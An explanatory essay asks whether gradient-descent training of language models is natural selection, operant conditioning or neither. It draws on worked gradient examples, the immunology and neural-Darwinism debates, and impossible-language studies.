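# Is gradient-descent training Darwinian selection, Skinnerian reinforcement or neither?

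## Training, natural selection and conditioning in brief

Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, including today's language models. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable quantities, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs are good by some measure. Two older theories also explain how many small changes can produce something well fitted to its surroundings. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explains this for populations over many generations, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning explains it for the behaviour of one animal within its lifetime. People have used both theories to describe how neural networks acquire their behaviour.

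The Darwinian answer is that training is natural selection run on a computer. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) defends a general version, arguing that most AI algorithms in use amount to evolutionary trial and error over a space of possible solutions. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro apply the idea to language models in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), counting each step of gradient descent as a small mutation. They argue that if training is evolution and not learning, the fluency of language models is no evidence that a child could learn grammar without an inborn basis. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a more cautious version, which treats a network's random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as a highly directed force that amplifies the useful ones.

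The Skinnerian answer compares training to conditioning, since the model does something, is rewarded, and then does it more often. The remaining answer is that neither comparison holds, because a computed gradient gives the direction of improvement before any change to the model has been tried. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) ties evolutionary claims to lineages of competing models, and only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection. This leaves room for the answer that neither comparison holds, because a single training run is not obviously a lineage.

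The answer may also differ between stages of training. In pretraining, the data contain the correct output for every prediction, whereas in reward-based fine-tuning the model produces its own outputs and receives a score for them. Reward-based fine-tuning plainly involves trial and error, but whether pretraining involves any is a large part of the dispute. A single verdict on "training" would therefore probably be wrong about one of them.

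### A gradient step, worked through

The number that training tries to lower is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Take a toy network with two weights, w1 and w2, and suppose that its loss is

(w1 − 3)² + (w2 + 1)²

The loss is zero when w1 is 3 and w2 is −1. If both weights start at 0, the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Here the slopes are 2(w1 − 3) and 2(w2 + 1), which at (0, 0) are −6 and 2. A small increase in w1 would therefore lower the loss, and a small increase in w2 would raise it. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.6, −0.2) and the loss falls to 5.76 + 0.64 = 6.4.

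The procedure computed two slopes at its current point and moved, without trying any alternative. A method based on random mutation might have drawn the change to (−0.5, 0.3), measured a loss of 13.94, discarded the change and drawn another. Plain gradient descent does not check whether its step has reduced the loss. At a learning rate of 1, the same slopes would move the weights to (6, −2), where the loss is 10 again, and the procedure would continue from there. At a learning rate of 0.1, the next step lowers the loss to about 4.1, and after ten steps it is near 0.12. The steps shrink because the slopes flatten towards the minimum.

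A modern language model has hundreds of billions of weights, and finding the slope of the loss for each one by nudging it separately would take about as many runs of the network as there are weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass. The network first computes its output from its input, layer by layer, and then the loss from the output. Backpropagation then works backward from the loss. Suppose that a weight *a* multiplies the input *x* to give *h*, and a weight *b* multiplies *h* to give the output *y*. The slope of the loss with respect to *b* is the slope with respect to *y*, times *h*. The slope with respect to *a* is the slope with respect to *y*, times *b*, times *x*. Both contain the slope with respect to *y*, so the procedure computes it once and passes it back, and it does the same at every layer of a deep network. According to *Impacts of Darwinian Evolution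 on Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2024), backpropagation and its variants are the most widely used way of training deep networks because they make explicit use of the gradient.

Real losses are averages over huge datasets, and computing an exact gradient for every step would take too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. In the toy example, one batch might give the loss (w1 − 2.6)² + (w2 + 1.5)². Its slopes at (0, 0) are −5.2 and 3, so the step leads to (0.52, −0.3). The true loss at that point is 6.64, compared with 6.4 after a step using the exact gradient. The next batch's estimate will be off in a different direction. The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of examples, and the weights and the batch together determine the step.

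### The stages of training a language model

Pretraining starts from random weights and a vast collection of existing text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. For example, if a vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and the second token is the right one, the loss is about 1.39. The model computes these probabilities from four raw scores, and the slopes of the loss with respect to those scores are 0.5, −0.75, 0.15 and 0.1. One step against the gradient raises the score of the right token and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. The procedure does not sample tokens from the model or grade its attempts.

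A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions up to September 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

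The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. Engineers collect example questions with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss. Only the text differs from pretraining, so any conclusion about the gradient steps of pretraining should also apply here.

Reinforcement learning takes its training signal from rewards. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it learns to do what brought reward. A reward of 0 does not indicate that the heater should have been on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, is trained on their choices to score any answer. The language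 model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more probable. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token towards a given text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and includes negative feedback about what to avoid. Training usually also includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want.

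The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as testing whether a mathematics answer is correct or code runs as it should.

Models vary widely in how much of each stage they receive. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with verifiable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples gathered largely from the resulting model, and then applied reinforcement learning again. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time,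 about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That share has grown quickly since, and by 2026 the leading models alternate between stages over many rounds.

Two common techniques blur the boundary between the stages. In rejection sampling, the model writes many candidate answers, a reward model picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on those. This is literally generate-and-test, but only the answers are tested, and the weights then change by ordinary gradient steps towards a fixed text. Direct preference optimisation takes gradient steps on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The model in training need not produce new answers, so it can learn from preferences without learning from its own attempts.

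### Natural selection and operant conditioning

Biologists commonly state the conditions for natural selection as Richard Lewontin did in 1970, in a passage that *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes in full. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation). Some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While these conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes.

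Arthur's example is the beaks of finches. If a share p of the birds have long beaks, and long-beaked birds have a fitness advantage s, the share grows in one generation by sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). If half the birds have long beaks and the advantage is 10 per cent, about 52.4 per cent of the next generation have long beaks. The proportion of long-beaked birds changes in this calculation, but no bird's beak changes length. In the two-weight example, there is only one network, which leaves no offspring, and training changes the network itself.

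Arthur grants that such cases fall outside Lewontin's conditions but still calls some of them "selection". Arthur proposes a wider category, cumulative selection, which requires that a system vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resemble the recent ones in how long it lasts. One example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Spinning all the wheels every second until they show a particular phrase would take an expected 10²⁵ years or so. Leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter cuts the wait to about ten minutes, and this requires only one lock rather than a population of them.

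Arthur also counts SGD as cumulative selection, because weights far from the optimum get large steps and so do not stay where they are. Arthur raises the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that including biased search in the category does little harm. That may be true when classifying processes that build complex things. The reply is less satisfactory if the question is whether training works by trying things out, because the lock shows many wrong letters before it reaches its phrase, and nothing in the step from (0, 0) to (0.6, −0.2) corresponds to a wrong letter.

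In operant conditioning, an animal acts, something good or bad follows, and the consequence changes how often the animal acts that way in similar situations later. For example, a rat that presses a lever by chance and gets food will press it more often. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

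The philosopher Daniel Dennett put natural selection and operant conditioning on a single scale, the "Tower of Generate and Test". Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the tower to a 1975 article in which Dennett argued that every adaptive improvement ultimately depends on producing variants and keeping the ones that work. Darwinian creatures adapt only across generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also adapt during their lives, by repeating actions that turned out well. Popperian creatures test their options in thought, and Gregorian creatures use cultural tools, especially language, to learn what others have found out.

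Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, called all four deliberate caricatures but stood by the principle behind them, that any account of learning must include something like natural selection if it is not to assume what it sets out to explain. Godfrey-Smith thinks the principle applies less widely, because an animal can learn which events go together without trying anything out. Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures both depend on generating variants and then testing them. If a gradient step contains no test, it fits neither category, and neural network training would be a very widely used counterexample to Dennett's principle.

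Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use Dennett's scheme to class language models as Darwinian creatures. They define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection over populations across generations, and they treat the space of all possible weight settings as the population. But a network in training occupies only one point in that space at a time, so it is hard to see what is being selected from what. They deny that the process is Skinnerian because the model is not an agent that receives rewards for its actions. That is a fair description of pretraining but not of RLHF, where the model writes answers and their scores determine how the weights change. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro mention RLHF only as a further layer of selection pressure, comparable to sexual selection.

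## The older dispute over selection and instruction in immunology and neuroscience

### Two theories of the antibody

In the 1950s, immunologists argued over much the same alternatives when they tried to explain antibodies. An antibody is a protein that binds to a foreign substance, called an antigen, and marks it for destruction. It binds well only if the two shapes fit closely. Karl Landsteiner had shown early in the century that animals make antibodies that fit even newly invented chemicals, so their genes could hardly contain a separate design for each one. *The Immune System*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, describes the theories that followed.

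According to the instruction theory, which Breinl and Haurowitz published in 1930 and Linus Pauling developed, the antigen is a template, and the antibody takes its shape by forming in direct contact with it. The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne pointed out several facts that this theory could not explain. Antibodies soon outnumber the antigens and persist long after the antigens have gone. A second infection brings a faster response than the first, even though the original templates have disappeared. Antibodies from late in a response also tend to fit better than early ones, whereas a fixed template should produce the same fit throughout.

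Jerne's *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955) reversed the order of events by proposing that an animal makes a varied stock of antibodies at random before any antigen arrives, and that the antigen then binds to whichever fits it. According to *Immunology (1955-1975)*, Jerne supposed that the antigen carried the matching antibody to a cell, which copied it. Frank Macfarlane Burnet applied the idea to cells. In a passage reproduced by Immunopaedia, he wrote that the body already contains families of cells, each suited to one or a few antigens, and that contact with an antigen stimulates the matching family. The matching cells divide, and their descendants make the same antibody. Immunologists still accept this theory, known as clonal selection. In 1976, Susumu Tonegawa found that the cells assemble their antibody genes by shuffling fragments, which explains how a body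 can make over 100 million kinds of antibody from far fewer genes. The dividing cells also mutate rapidly, and the better-fitting mutants multiply in turn, so later antibodies fit better than early ones.

Instruction and selection theories both explain why antibodies fit their antigens. In instruction theories the antigen determines the antibody's shape, whereas in selection theories it changes only how many cells there are of each kind, so a cell that makes a roughly suitable antibody must already exist. *Four Ways from Universal to Particular* (2014) stresses that the variants must be real things, such as antibodies at low concentration, before selection can amplify any of them. This requirement rules out van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's treatment of all possible weight settings as a population.

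### From antibodies to learning

In 1967, Jerne asked whether learning might work like the immune system. Biologists had first explained the adaptation of species, the resistance of bacteria to drugs, the production of certain enzymes and the formation of antibodies by some kind of instruction, and each time a selective theory had replaced the instructive one. Jerne concludes, in a passage quoted in Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, that "perhaps learning is not learning either". A year earlier, in a passage included in Today in Science History's *Niels K. Jerne Quotes*, he had compared the selection theory of antibodies to Socrates's claim that all learning is recollection, since the theory holds that the animal had the ability to make the antibody all along. If the same is true of the brain, experience can only bring out patterns that are already there.

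The historical pattern is suggestive as an argument about brains, but it has little force for artificial networks, because engineers wrote the rule that changes the weights and can read it. A distinction drawn by the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whom Cziko also quotes, is easier to apply to a known procedure. Changeux held that instruction takes one step and selection takes two, because selection must produce variants before anything can choose among them. Gradient descent computes the slopes and changes the weights accordingly, without first producing variants, so by this criterion it is instruction.

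Changeux set out his own selective theory of the brain with two colleagues in *A Theory of the Epigenesis of Neuronal Networks by Selective Stabilization* (Changeux, Courrége and Danchin, 1973). In their theory, a growing brain makes more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it will keep. At first the synapses are labile, meaning that each can either become stable or degenerate. This surplus provides the variation, and the brain's own activity determines which synapses survive. Those that take part in its functioning stabilise, while others disappear. In a passage reproduced in Cziko's *Brain Evolution and Development*, Changeux concedes that a maturing brain looks as if it were receiving instructions, but insists that activity can act only on connections that already exist. He later extended the theory to adults, proposing that their brains spontaneously produce short-lived patterns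 of activity, which he called pre-representations, and store those that resonate with sensory input.

Gerald Edelman came to neuroscience from immunology, and his theory clearly resembles clonal selection. In *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993), the unit of selection is the neuronal group, a collection of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Groups vary because no exact wiring plan governs how cells divide, move and die during development. Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, making certain groups more likely to respond to similar signals later. Edelman acknowledges that, unlike organisms in evolution, the groups do not reproduce. He calls what happens to them "differential amplification".

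In Edelman's account, inherited "value" systems determine what is selected. He illustrates this with Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a jointed arm. One of its values is that seeing is better than not seeing. Whenever light strongly stimulates the centre of its retina, the simulation strengthens the synapses that were active shortly before. After experience with randomly moving objects, the eye tracks them, although nobody programmed it to do so. Without the value systems, its behaviour did not settle into any useful pattern. Edelman emphasises that no outside observer or device supplies a measure of error. The value signal also does not indicate which way the eye should have turned, so it resembles the reward in reinforcement learning more than the correct next token in pretraining.

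### Crick and Michod on Edelman

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was by then working on the brain. He criticised Edelman's 1987 book, also called *Neural Darwinism*, in print. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he also criticised it in front of a university audience in San Diego. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes the main passages of the exchange that followed. Crick wrote in 1989 that he could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and what happens in a developing brain. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod replied that he had reached the opposite conclusion.

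Michod compared natural selection with Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection step by step. In natural selection, organisms differ in how well they suit their environment, so they differ in reproductive success. Given the rules of inheritance, genotype frequencies then change. In Edelman's theory, neuronal groups differ in their connections, so they respond differently to a stimulus. Given the rules by which synapses change, the probabilities of future responses then change. Reproductive success in natural selection corresponds to the probability of responding in Edelman's theory.

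Crick accepted that synapses could be described as undergoing selection, since strengthening a connection is comparable to increasing the number of cells of one kind in the immune system. He thought one could therefore speak of a "theory of synaptic selection", but that this "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". He objected to the idea that selection acts on groups of neurons. In Edelman's simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was too extreme to count as selection among groups and suggested calling it "group formation".

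His remark about neural nets applies to gradient descent. If strengthening some connections and weakening others is enough for selection, then training by backpropagation is selection, but so is nearly every other proposed learning rule. The term would no longer distinguish trial and error from its alternatives. The comparison with cell numbers is also loose. In 1998, the neuroscientist Paul Adams likened the strengthening of a synapse to replication and its weakening to death. Fernando and colleagues object that two copies in evolution normally separate, whereas a strengthened synapse is still one synapse. The comparison is even weaker for artificial networks, because a weight can become negative, which a number of copies cannot do.

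### Selected, but not Darwinian

Fernando and colleagues think the disagreement arose partly because "selection" has more than one meaning, a distinction they take from the evolutionary theorist George Price. In everyday use, to select is to pick a subset from a set, such as the ripe apples from a basket. Darwinian selection differs because offspring are new individuals, not a subset of their parents. Price wanted a definition that covered both, so he defined selection as occurring whenever the amounts of things in a later collection depend non-randomly on some property the things had in an earlier one.

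This is a very wide definition, which Price himself thought would cover choosing a radio station by turning a dial. It certainly covers Edelman's theory, if the property is a group's pattern of connections and the amount is its probability of becoming active. Michod's analogy therefore holds in this general sense. (The general sense also has an algebraic form, the Price equation, which Fernando and colleagues fault for giving no step-by-step procedure.)

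They use a stricter test for Darwinian evolution proper, taken from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A unit of evolution must multiply, making copies that can make further copies. There must also be several kinds of unit, each tending to produce its own kind (inheritance), and the copying must sometimes be inexact (variability). A mule fails this test, though it is alive, because it does not multiply. Fire does multiply, but it has no inheritance and so never accumulates adaptations.

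Neuronal groups fail this test because they make no copies of themselves. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist but that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for it. They reach the same conclusion about Changeux's original theory because it has one long period of overproduction followed by one of pruning, whereas Darwinian evolution runs through many generations. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, also suggest that the name is a misnomer. They add copying in their own model, where a population of small networks produces patterns of activity, and the best pattern returns to the networks with copying errors and retrains some of them. Darwinian evolution is therefore possible in principle inside a brain or a computer, provided that something in it copies itself or is copied.

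The cells that make antibodies pass Maynard Smith's test because they divide, inherit their antibody genes and mutate. Edelman's theory of the brain includes a varied population and amplification, as clonal selection does, but no copying. An ordinary training run has even less in common with clonal selection because it involves only one network.

### Where following a gradient belongs

The distinction matters because copying can make a search much more effective. Fernando and colleagues classify search procedures by imagining robots looking for the highest point in hilly country.

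- In solitary search, one robot moves to a nearby spot, reads the altitude and normally stays only if it has gone up. This class includes stochastic hill-climbing and simulated annealing, which sometimes accept a worse position to avoid getting stuck.
- In parallel search, many robots do this independently.
- In parallel search with competition, robots on higher ground get more of the available search steps, but they do not share their locations. Fernando and colleagues put reinforcement learning here, along with the theories of Edelman and Changeux.
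- In search with competition and transmission of information, robots on high ground can recruit others to join them, which amounts to copying a location. Natural selection, the adaptive immune system and genetic algorithms belong here.

Fernando and colleagues compared several of these procedures on the difficult problem of designing a controller that steers a robot towards a white triangle and away from a rectangle under changing light. Each method could test 8 million candidates, and a perfect score was 1. An evolutionary algorithm with its population spread over a grid scored 1 in every run, and a second evolutionary algorithm averaged 0.82. A population of hill-climbers that competed for search steps but did not copy one another averaged 0.38. Solitary hill-climbers restarting from random points averaged 0.15 or less. All the methods used the same mutations, so Fernando and colleagues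 credit the difference to selection combined with copying. But they had chosen a problem with noisy scores and few regions of good solutions, and none of the methods could compute a gradient. The result therefore supports their distinction between competition and copying but gives no reason to expect evolution to outperform backpropagation.

The classification covers only generate-and-test procedures, so it does not include backpropagation. Training resembles solitary search in that it maintains a single network, but the solitary robot has to move before it can find out whether a move was good. A robot using gradient descent would instead get its direction from the slope where it stands.

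The term "gradient" can hide this difference. Fernando and colleagues liken the searches of Edelman and Changeux to stochastic gradient ascent, a term they take from Sebastian Seung's model of a "hedonistic synapse". Seung's synapse releases its chemical signal at random. Reward after a release makes further releases more probable, and reward after a failure to release makes them less probable. Over many trials, these changes tend to climb the gradient of reward. The synapse finds this gradient by trial and error, whereas backpropagation calculates its gradient from the network's equations and a known target.

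### Backpropagation as instruction

Backpropagation with a target is a form of instruction under the older contrast. The target specifies what the output should have been, and the error determines which way each weight should change. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. Let the input be 1, the target 6 and the loss the squared difference between output and target. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 2, the output is 2. The slopes of the loss are −16 for *a* and −8 for *b*, so both weights should rise. With small enough steps, they settle near 2.16 and 2.77, where their product is 6.

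If the weights start at −1 and −2, the output is again 2 and the error is the same, but both slopes are now positive. The weights fall and settle near −2.16 and −2.77. The target fixed the output in both cases, but the starting point determined which pair of weights would produce it. In a network with billions of weights, the target leaves far more undetermined, including what the intermediate layers come to represent. An essay in The New York Review of Books similarly describes neural networks as receiving instructions about what to do but not how to do it. Backpropagation is therefore a looser kind of instruction than Pauling's template, which was supposed to mould the binding site itself.

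The argument applies to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a score instead of a target. Backpropagation still computes how each weight should change to make an answer more or less probable, but the direction now depends on the answer's score. This stage is therefore closer to Darwin III than to the template theory.

Selectionists have a serious reply, which Cziko takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell and uses against critics who say that scientists do not guess blindly. Any guidance relies on knowledge that must have come from somewhere. That knowledge may have come from earlier guidance, but the chain must begin with someone or something trying variants without knowing which would work. A language model's targets come from people who wrote, revised and discarded text, and its training method comes from researchers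 who tried many others. On this argument, backpropagation passes on knowledge gained through earlier selection.

This may well be right about where the guidance comes from, but the gradient step still does not test variants. A tailor may have learned the trade by trial and error and still cut today's suit directly from the customer's measurements. To show that training itself is selective, selectionists would need the kind of evidence that settled the dispute over antibodies. They would have to show that the useful variants are already present in the untrained network and that training mainly amplifies them.

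## Conceptual tests of whether a gradient step is selection

### Language models as evolved creatures

The fullest recent case for the Darwinian answer comes from a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar, so they must be born with some of its structure, which he called Universal Grammar. Language models now write grammatical text, and critics such as Steven Piantadosi have concluded from this that Chomsky was wrong. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro reply that these critics confuse three processes: maturation, in which an inborn faculty develops when a child hears speech; learning, which depends entirely on exposure; and evolution. If training is evolution, a language model's success is not evidence about how children acquire language.

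One of van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's examples is a Dutch contraction. Speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they cannot shorten *dat is* in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Parents do not teach children this. Language models seem to follow the restriction too, and van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro explain this by saying that weight settings that violate it predict text badly and are "gradually eliminated".

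They treat all possible weight settings as the population, each gradient step as a small mutation, the random starting weights as the initial variation, the training text as the environment, and prediction error as the selection pressure. A model "survives" if it predicts well and otherwise "dies", though they acknowledge that these words are metaphors. They call the architecture, meaning the fixed arrangement of layers and connections, a "digital genome" because it limits what the network can come to represent, much as Universal Grammar is supposed to limit which languages a child can acquire.

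They also compare timescales, citing a ChatGPT estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They count each of billions of weight updates as a generation and say that language models go through more generations than life on Earth has in its whole history. This is wrong even by their own count, because a line of bacteria dividing once a day for 3.5 billion years would go through more than a trillion generations.

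Comparing a network's architecture to a genome has a more serious problem. An organism's genome mutates and its offspring inherit the mutations, but a network's architecture normally stays the same throughout training while its weights change. The mutations in this scheme therefore happen outside the genome.

### Buckman's version

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out differences between AI training and human learning. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever reads. Fine-tuning a network on one skill can also severely degrade its performance on another, whereas human skills fade slowly. Buckman therefore compares training with human evolution, which stored the experience of countless ancestors in DNA, and compares human learning with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its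 prompt while its weights stay the same.

Buckman says the analogy fits poorly in two ways. Large language models already have more weights than human DNA can account for, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn.

The analogy is useful for describing a slow process that stores knowledge and a fast one that uses it. But a slow process need not work by trial and error, and needing a great deal of text does not show that training tests variants. Buckman also connects evolution and training mathematically, arguing that under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation calculates the same change much more efficiently. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a result of this kind for networks trained by small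 random mutations.

Two different kinds of procedure can have the same expected result. For example, rolling a fair die 10,000 times and averaging the scores gives about 3.5. Adding the numbers on its faces and dividing by six gives 3.5 without any trials.

### The conditions one by one

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) compares gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which trains networks by imitating evolution. Both methods trained networks with the same small architecture. The genetic algorithm started with 100 networks and scored each by its loss. It then made the next generation from the three best, with small random changes to their weights, and repeated this for 4,000 generations. Gradient descent trained one network for 2,000 passes through the data.

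The table applies the usual conditions for natural selection to both methods, to the random elements in ordinary training, and to the larger populations of networks that engineers work with.

| Process | Is there a population at any moment? | Is variation blind? | Is anything copied more than its rivals? | Is there inheritance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Yes, 100 networks | Yes | Yes, the three best | Yes |
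| One SGD run | No, one network | No, the loss determines the step | No | No offspring, though each state resembles the last |
| Random starting weights | No, one draw per run | Yes | No | No offspring, though later weights build on them |
| Batch noise | No | Yes | No | No offspring, though its effects carry forward |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Yes | Partly | Only if the winner seeds another round | Only if the winner seeds another round |
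| Successive model versions | Yes | Partly | Yes, successful designs | Yes |

A single training run fails the tests of population and copying, and its main source of change, the gradient, is not blind. The random starting weights are blind variation, but a run starts from only one set of them. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* avoids this difficulty by looking for variation among the patterns of weights inside one network. Whether those patterns compete has to be tested on real networks, and even if they do, that would not make the whole network a population.

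Batch noise is harder to classify. The random choice of examples shifts each step whether or not the shift will help, but SGD then computes the next step from the new position without checking whether it did. Noise might still push networks out of some regions of weight space more easily than others, so that they tend to settle where it disturbs them least. That would be a kind of selection by persistence, and it is probably the closest thing to selection of whole networks in an ordinary run.

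Engineers do test and select from populations of networks that actually exist. In a hyperparameter sweep, they train several networks with different settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the best. They may also save copies of one network at different points in a run and choose the copy that does best on text kept out of training. When a developer bases its next model on the designs that worked best, those designs are also copied and inherited, although the variation is not fully blind because engineers make informed guesses. The history of language models therefore looks a good deal more Darwinian than the training of any one model.

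### A mutation that needs no test

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's argument is weakest where they call a gradient step a mutation. By their own definition, evolution requires blind variation. A biological mutation arises regardless of whether it will be useful, and is then tested by whether the organism survives and reproduces. Gradient descent uses information about what would be useful to calculate the change in the first place. They write that backpropagation adjusts the weights to improve prediction, which is hard to reconcile with blindness.

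Suppose a model in training gives too much probability to *das* where the text has *dat is*. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affected that error, and the next step changes the weights to make *dat* more probable there. No second network with a different version of the rule ever exists, so the step eliminates nothing.

Gradient descent takes one small step without trying the others or measuring their losses. A defender might still say that it selects this step from all the small steps it could have taken, but that is true only in the sense that a plumb line selects the vertical from all possible directions. The next batch doesn't test the step either, because gradient descent keeps the step whatever the loss on that batch is.

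### Improvement without foresight

A better version of the Darwinian answer drops the population, the mutations and the copying, and keeps only the idea that complex results can accumulate through many small improvements without foresight. Natural selection cannot favour a half-built organ that will be useful only later. Gradient descent likewise follows the slope at its current position and has no information about a better solution beyond a region of higher loss. Buckman calls both "locally-greedy optimization", meaning that they favour immediate improvement.

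Arthur's theory of cumulative selection is the most exact statement of this idea. It explains how much a process can achieve without planning ahead, even when every intermediate stage has to be viable. In one word game, for example, a player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, and every stage must be a real word: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Arthur models the hardest case, in which the letters must become correct in one fixed order. For four letters and an alphabet of 26, guessing the whole word at random takes 456,976 tries on average. A search that keeps each correct letter takes about 101 and needs no population or reproduction.

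Arthur counts SGD as cumulative selection because weights near their best values change slowly and so persist for longer. The two-weight example can show how much this persistence contributes. At a learning rate of 0.1, each exact gradient step reduces a weight's distance from its best value by a fifth, so the distance falls to a tenth of the original in about ten steps. Suppose instead that each step is still a fifth of the current distance, but a coin toss decides its direction. Each step then multiplies the distance by 0.8 or 1.2, and one of each multiplies it by 0.96. The distance in a typical run still shrinks, but it takes about 113 steps to fall to a tenth. The average loss across many runs rises, because a few runs end up very far from the best values.

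So persistence explains part of the result of training, as Arthur would expect, but the computed direction explains most of it. The repaired Darwinian answer is right that training lacks foresight, and it gives a good reason to expect that training, like evolution, may settle on solutions a planner would have avoided. It no longer implies that training works by trial and error, or that training involves competing variants whose fate could explain the result.

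### Whether impossible languages could settle the matter

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro make a testable prediction. If training has produced something like Universal Grammar in a model, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little text, and it should have as much trouble as people do with a language designed to break the universal rules. Linguists call these "impossible languages". A typical one has a rule based on counting words, because, according to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), dependencies in natural languages follow the grouping of words into phrases and never their linear order. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) explains that experiments with impossible languages test whether models and people fail to learn the same languages.

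The results conflict. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained models on English and on altered versions of it, and the models learned English more efficiently. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The final loss was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 for a reversed version. But these runs lasted only about 140 to 170 steps, so they are weak evidence of what the models could eventually learn.

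*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that models in such experiments learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest one consisted of randomly shuffled words, which any learner would find difficult. Studies of more languages also weaken the original finding. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested several language families and found that real languages as a group were not clearly separated from impossible ones by how easily models learned them. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* reports that models learned each real language about as easily as its own impossible variants.

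How people learn impossible languages is also uncertain. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points to a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* cites the same experiment as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages. Better evidence will be hard to get because, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) notes, adults bring their own languages to such experiments, and raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

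The prediction concerns a model already trained on human languages. The usual experiment does not test it, because it trains a new model on each language and so reveals the biases of the architecture and the training method. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can give a network an entirely different set of inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A proper test would continue training a pretrained model on two languages missing from its data, one human and one impossible but equally complex.

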